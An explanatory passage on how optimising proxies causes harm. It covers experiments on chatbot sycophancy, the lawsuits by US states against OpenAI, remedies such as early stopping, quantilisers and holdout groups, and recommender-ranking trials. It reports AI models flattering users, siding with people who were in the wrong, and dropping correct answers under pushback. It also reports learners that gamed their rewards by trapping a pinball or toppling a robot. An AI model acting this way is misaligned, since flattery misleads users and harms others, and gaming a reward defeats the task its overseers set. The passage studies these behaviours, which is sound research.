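In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

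Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half got one that was about as flattering as commercial models, and the rest got one that was not. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower, or about 10%. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that they rated its answers 9% higher for quality.

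If a user decides not to apologise, part of the harm falls on a friend or partner who never used the chatbot. The user is satisfied, so a thumbs-up rating would count the conversation as a success. But the experiment only measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they apologised the following week. Some of the people who became more certain they were right may also have been correct.

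The experiment also compared two chatbots only with each other, so it can't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that comparison. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then got no chatbot, an ordinary one or an especially flattering one.

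People who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the ordinary chatbot, even though it offered 63% more arguments for a person's view than against it. The especially flattering chatbot brought them together less, but it didn't drive them apart. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. People's views probably converged, rather than hardening, because even a slanted adviser supplies useful facts, and people who are used to flattery discount it.

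These findings are compatible, because a quarrel with a sister threatens a person's self-respect in a way that a decision about a hypothetical investment doesn't. On present evidence, a flattering chatbot can be better than no adviser for many ordinary choices, but worse than a frank one for somebody who may owe an apology. Some people also value the validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found ChatGPT's support therapeutic, and others who lost confidence in their work once they realised the praise was empty.

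### Do people want still more flattery?

Evidence suggests that people like flattery only up to a point, so tuning chatbots on user approval would not necessarily make them ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the especially flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, got a similar result with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model more recent than GPT-4o. They tested it with instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, and with no such instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, the model was right 82% of the time if told to be objective, 60% with no such instructions and 9% if told to be very flattering.

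About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss politics or to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. The version made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their emails were. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed modest effects.

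People may therefore like roughly the amount of flattery that chatbots already offer. In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. About 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

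A company that tunes on approval would then have little reason to make its chatbot either more flattering or more frank. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 other models from 17 companies, which found no rise in sycophancy over time. But sycophancy has persisted since OpenAI promised to test for it. On one standard test, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time without special instructions, and 55% of the time when Naveed and Fain told it to put accuracy first.

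The April 2025 update fits the pattern less well, because users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like a version that soon drew widespread complaints. Perhaps they enjoyed the praise at first and found it irritating after a few days. Or perhaps most people went on liking it, and the complaints came from a minority whose dislike didn't show up in the averages.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

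On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

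OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information or similar purposes. Such an average is a poor guide to the few who use it most, and in the simulations by Williams and colleagues a small minority suffered all the harm.

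The eight lawsuits are not independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their suits, share lawyers and use long identical passages. PPC Land reports that Florida, which had sued in June, calls sycophancy a designed feature of GPT-4o in its complaint. In a separate investigation, 42 state attorneys general have demanded information from OpenAI, but Uko notes in Tom's Hardware that this is not a finding of wrongdoing.

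The evidence is stronger for the less serious harms. OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 version encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and randomised experiments show that flattery can change how people judge their own quarrels, at least briefly. To link a chatbot to a person's suicide or delusion, a court has to decide what would have happened to that person without it. Experiments are unlikely to help, because researchers could not ethically assign people in a mental health crisis to a chatbot that encourages them.

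The states' claim about design is also unproven. OpenAI says it never intended the flattery, and it withdrew the update within days, as we would expect if its proxy had failed. Yet it had discussed the risk beforehand, and it released the update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. That looks more like carelessness than a plan to keep people hooked. We would learn more from internal records of how much weight OpenAI gave to return visits when it chose between versions. The lawsuits may make these records public, as New Mexico's did with Meta's research.

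## What reduces the harm, and what does it cost?

A deployer can reduce the harm by stopping the optimiser sooner, changing its objective, limiting what it may do or measuring its effects for longer. Each remedy has some theory or evidence to support it, but each needs information that the original objective leaves out, and most lower the score the deployer was trying to raise. The deployer may still benefit if that score was a poor proxy for what it wanted. If it profits by harming other people, it usually won't benefit, so someone else has to make it act.

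### Stopping early

In the example with happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone first raised true utility from 6 to 6.58 and then lowered it to 4.25. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for stopping the search before true utility starts to fall, which doesn't require observing true utility during the search.

The rule treats each reward as a direction, and it needs an upper limit on the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. At an angle of zero, the two rank every policy in the same order. An optimiser with room to move goes straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90°. When it hits a limit, such as the edge of a budget, it has to slide along the edge, and each step then earns less. The optimiser should stop as soon as

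proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × largest possible gain per unit of movement.

Beyond that point, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would be falling, and it might be the true one.

In the two-feature example, the proxy (x) lies at 45° to true utility (x + y). While some budget remains, each unit of movement raises x by 1. Once the budget runs out at (3.58, 3), each unit raises x by only 0.55. This is less than sin 45° (0.71), so the optimiser stops there, exactly where true utility peaks. A designer who trusts the proxy too much might estimate the angle as 10°. The optimiser would then continue to about (4.09, 1.58), where utility is 5.67, lower than at the start.

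Karwowski and colleagues tested a rule that stops optimisation when any plausible true reward might fall. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Full optimisation brought the true reward down from its peak in 19% of their experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the simulation, because it can stop while the actual true reward is still rising.

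The angle is also hard to know. A reader commenting on *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers' blog post about the paper, objected that real proxies tend to break down completely in new conditions, and gave the example of a British bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the angle compares rewards across all situations equally, so it may be large even when two rewards agree in familiar situations. But a designer who estimated the angle before anyone had thought of a snake farm would probably have underestimated it.

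Neth describes a less demanding procedure, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop if things seem to be getting worse overall, and build a better proxy before starting again. This doesn't require knowing an angle or measuring every feature, but someone has to notice the decline. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because users complained at once, but other harms take longer to appear. Neth adds that an institution may have legal reasons to carry on.

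Both procedures therefore depend on a sign of harm from outside the objective, such as an expert's judgement or a record of accidents. The deployer has to pay for that information and then give up any further gain in score. This may be worthwhile for a company that wanted happier users, but the owner of a pricing program would lose money, because the extra profit is real however much customers suffer.

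### Updating the objective

A designer can keep replacing the proxy instead of stopping the optimiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer regularly work out each feature's sensitivity, the extra utility it yields per unit of budget, and build the next proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity. At (4, 2) in the two-feature example, beauty's sensitivity is four times that of happiness. If the designer makes beauty the new proxy, utility climbs from 6 towards its maximum of 6.64. The designer then has to step in again, because an optimiser left to maximise beauty would end with no happiness.

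Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this method keeps raising true utility up to a point. The optimiser must not waste resources, meaning it lowers an unmeasured feature only when that helps a measured one. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy, which would have been difficult with the program that sold 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. If the optimiser might waste resources, the only choice with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

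Neth objects that the method requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, when people use proxies because they can't do this. The objection is convincing for beauty, but less so for measurable things that somebody merely left out. For instance, the maker of the health-care score already had the data for a better target, and its customers wanted one.

### Asking users what they value

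A platform can also include users' own judgements in its ranking. It might ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the weighted prediction to the post's score. With a reply weight of 5, the wedding photo scored 0.31 and the complaint about cyclists 0.48. If the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worthwhile and a 30% chance for the complaint, any weight above about 0.57 puts the photo first again.

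In their 2022 review of recommender systems, Stray and colleagues listed feedback that doesn't come from behaviour as an open problem in the field. Satisfaction can be misleading, because research they cite suggests that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, while users may not notice controls that change a lot. Users also answer for themselves and not for the people a post attacks. When researchers rebuilt Twitter feeds from users' stated preferences, the feeds still contained attacks on the other party.

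If ranking posts by users' survey responses promotes those that draw fewer clicks, the platform loses advertising revenue. It might recover the money if satisfied users stay for years, but a short test wouldn't show whether they do.

### Ranking across political divides

Cross-divide ranking addresses the harm to other people more directly. It promotes posts that people on both sides are likely to value, so a post that pleases one party by insulting the other scores badly. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a ranking of this kind alongside four others on Facebook, Reddit and X. Its polarisation index combined people's feelings towards the two parties with how comfortable they were having friends from the other side.

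| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
| Constructive posts, less toxicity | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Cross-party approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
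| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and their average was statistically significant. Each ranking had only about 1,400 participants, so the trial doesn't establish whether cross-party approval works by itself.

On average, participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues calculate that the combined shift of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100, but empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not measurably change. Because the trial had ten main outcomes, one of them could more easily pass a significance test by luck. The results of the five rankings agree with each other and with the shift that Piccardi and colleagues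 found on X, and this agreement is therefore more persuasive than the test.

Average use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X. Ranking posts by cross-party approval, however, significantly reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones looks like the best option, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's reported experience. Adding news reduced polarisation by about as much, but users reported worse experiences and didn't become better informed.

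Much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the platform, such as supporters of the other party. Providing it would slightly reduce use of Facebook but might increase use of X. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and other creators would have a reason to write differently. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the software scores as constructive.

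### Limits and penalties

A hard limit forbids an outcome no matter how much it would add to the score. In the two-feature example, a rule that beauty may not fall below 2 makes the optimiser finish at (4, 2) instead of (4.25, 0). Its score falls by about 6%, while true utility rises from 4.25 to 6. The deployer bears the loss in score, so it is unlikely to set such a limit unless it cares about beauty or the law requires one.

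Limits suit harms that someone can name and check. For example, the New Mexico court banned recommending a child's account to an adult stranger. Limits do little about harms their wording doesn't cover, and the new laws on shared pricing software may not cover high prices set by separate programs. An optimiser that can no longer cut one feature may cut another instead.

A side-effect penalty is meant to protect features that nobody has named. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the simplest version, in which the optimiser must leave every unmeasured feature unchanged. If the proxy values the measured features correctly, true utility then rises by as much as the proxy does. From (3, 3), the optimiser would spend the rest of the budget on happiness and stop at 6.58.

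Nobody can list every feature that matters, so some researchers have proposed penalising change in general:

new objective = proxy − λ × change in the world

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty on change. One proposal measures change by comparing the world with how it would have been if the AI had never existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this comparison to remain hard to make reliably. The penalty also favours the status quo, even when the status quo is bad. A general penalty would discourage a health-care program from enrolling far more Black patients, because that would be a large change.

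### Choosing at random among good options

A quantiliser takes options from a trusted source, such as the things a person might ordinarily do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the best few instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed the method, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises her work in its post *New paper* (2015). *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to choosing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might select the rotten one.

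If the quantiliser picks from the top tenth, no option is more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted source. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of picking at random from that source. With the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times.

Suppose an app's staff have written 1,000 notifications, with an average open rate of 5%. Five are false alarms, such as "Your account is locked", and each has an open rate of 30%, the highest of any message. The 100 most-opened messages are these five and 95 honest ones with an average open rate of 10%. The five most-opened honest messages each have an open rate of 12%. The last column assumes that sending one false alarm does as much harm as one opened message does good.

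| Rule | Opened | False alarms | Net value per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any message | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 11% | 5% | 6 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 21% | 50% | −29 |
| Always pick the best | 30% | 100% | −70 |

Picking from the top tenth of messages more than doubles the share opened compared with picking at random, and users are better off. The company gives up nearly two-thirds of the openings it could have had. It still sends some false alarms, and at one message a day, a user has about a 79% chance of getting at least one false alarm in a month.

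The method depends as much on the trusted source as on the rule. It works in this example because only five messages in a thousand are harmful. On a platform where many creators already write to provoke, the top tenth of posts could all be provocative, and a guarantee of no more than ten times the usual harm would offer little protection. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

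Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, with recordings of human play as the trusted source. In a pinball game, an ordinary learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. In another task, a learner was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning, so it leaned until the robot fell over. The quantilisers beat the ordinary learners on the true reward in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse in the other two. A company might therefore do as well by copying its staff's usual choices as by using a quantiliser.

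*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimisation as a safeguard because the safety gained doesn't justify the general loss in an AI system's performance. The paper is more positive about shortening the horizon over which a system learns, which can prevent elaborate long-term schemes without hurting short-term performance. For an app that sends notifications, the objection to weaker optimisation is mainly commercial, because a rival that always sends the most-opened message may win more users, at least at first.

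### Measuring for longer

An ordinary A/B test may end before a harm appears. To catch slower effects, a company can keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. If the group goes without a whole year's changes, the company can also measure the combined effect of changes that looked harmless one at a time.

Suppose an extra notification raises visits by 3% immediately but drives away an additional 1% of the remaining users each month. A two-week test would favour the notification. After three months the gain is gone, and after a year visits are about 9% lower than they would have been. Pinterest had a similar problem with a ranking reward that looked good at first but led less active users to return less often.

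To run a holdout, the company has to delay its decision or maintain two versions, and users in the holdout group miss any real improvements. But the company also avoids changes that lose customers, so the holdout can pay for itself. A holdout only reveals effects on things the company records, however. If the extra notification makes people sleep less but they keep visiting, a year of visit counts won't reveal the harm.

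### A sleep reminder that kept people up

One remedy, a campaign to get late-night viewers to go to bed, had the opposite effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the campaign, which one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for a week in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform gave these videos a ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

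The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, users assigned to the bonus had 14.75% higher late-night use and 2.2% higher total use. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched, and that when these people responded to the campaign's reminders, it learned to show them more entertainment and less of other subjects. The table shows relative changes over the eight weeks after the campaign.

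| Subject | Share of recommendations | Number of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.9% | +6.8% |
| Anime | +2.5% | +4.2% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +0.6% | +2.1% |
| Civic news | −0.9% | +0.5% |
| Current affairs | −1.3% | +0.9% |
| Farming and rural life | −1.5% | −1.2% |
| Cars | −1.8% | −2.5% |
| Books | −2.4% | −0.8% |

These changes are small. Games, for example, rose from about 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%. News fell as a share of recommendations, but people received slightly more of it because they used the app more. Videos about books, cars and rural life fell in both share and number, so their makers bore some of the loss from a campaign they had nothing to do with.

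Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred what the algorithm learned from what it later recommended. The reminders might also have worked as advertisements for the platform. The short-video recommender doesn't control live streams, and viewing of those did not change, which is evidence against a general rise in enthusiasm for the app. But only 18% of the users assigned to the bonus saw a reminder. If the whole effect came through the extra reminder viewings, a single short video would have nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached, an effect so large that it is hard to explain by any mechanism. The study didn't measure sleep or wellbeing.

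The reminders changed what people saw but did not change the ranking's objective, so the recommender could respond to interest in the celebrities by showing more entertainment. The platform could have kept responses to the reminders out of the recommender's training data, or given viewing after 1 a.m. no weight in the ranking. Either change might have worked better, but if it had succeeded, the platform would have lost some of its late-night audience and the advertising that goes with it.
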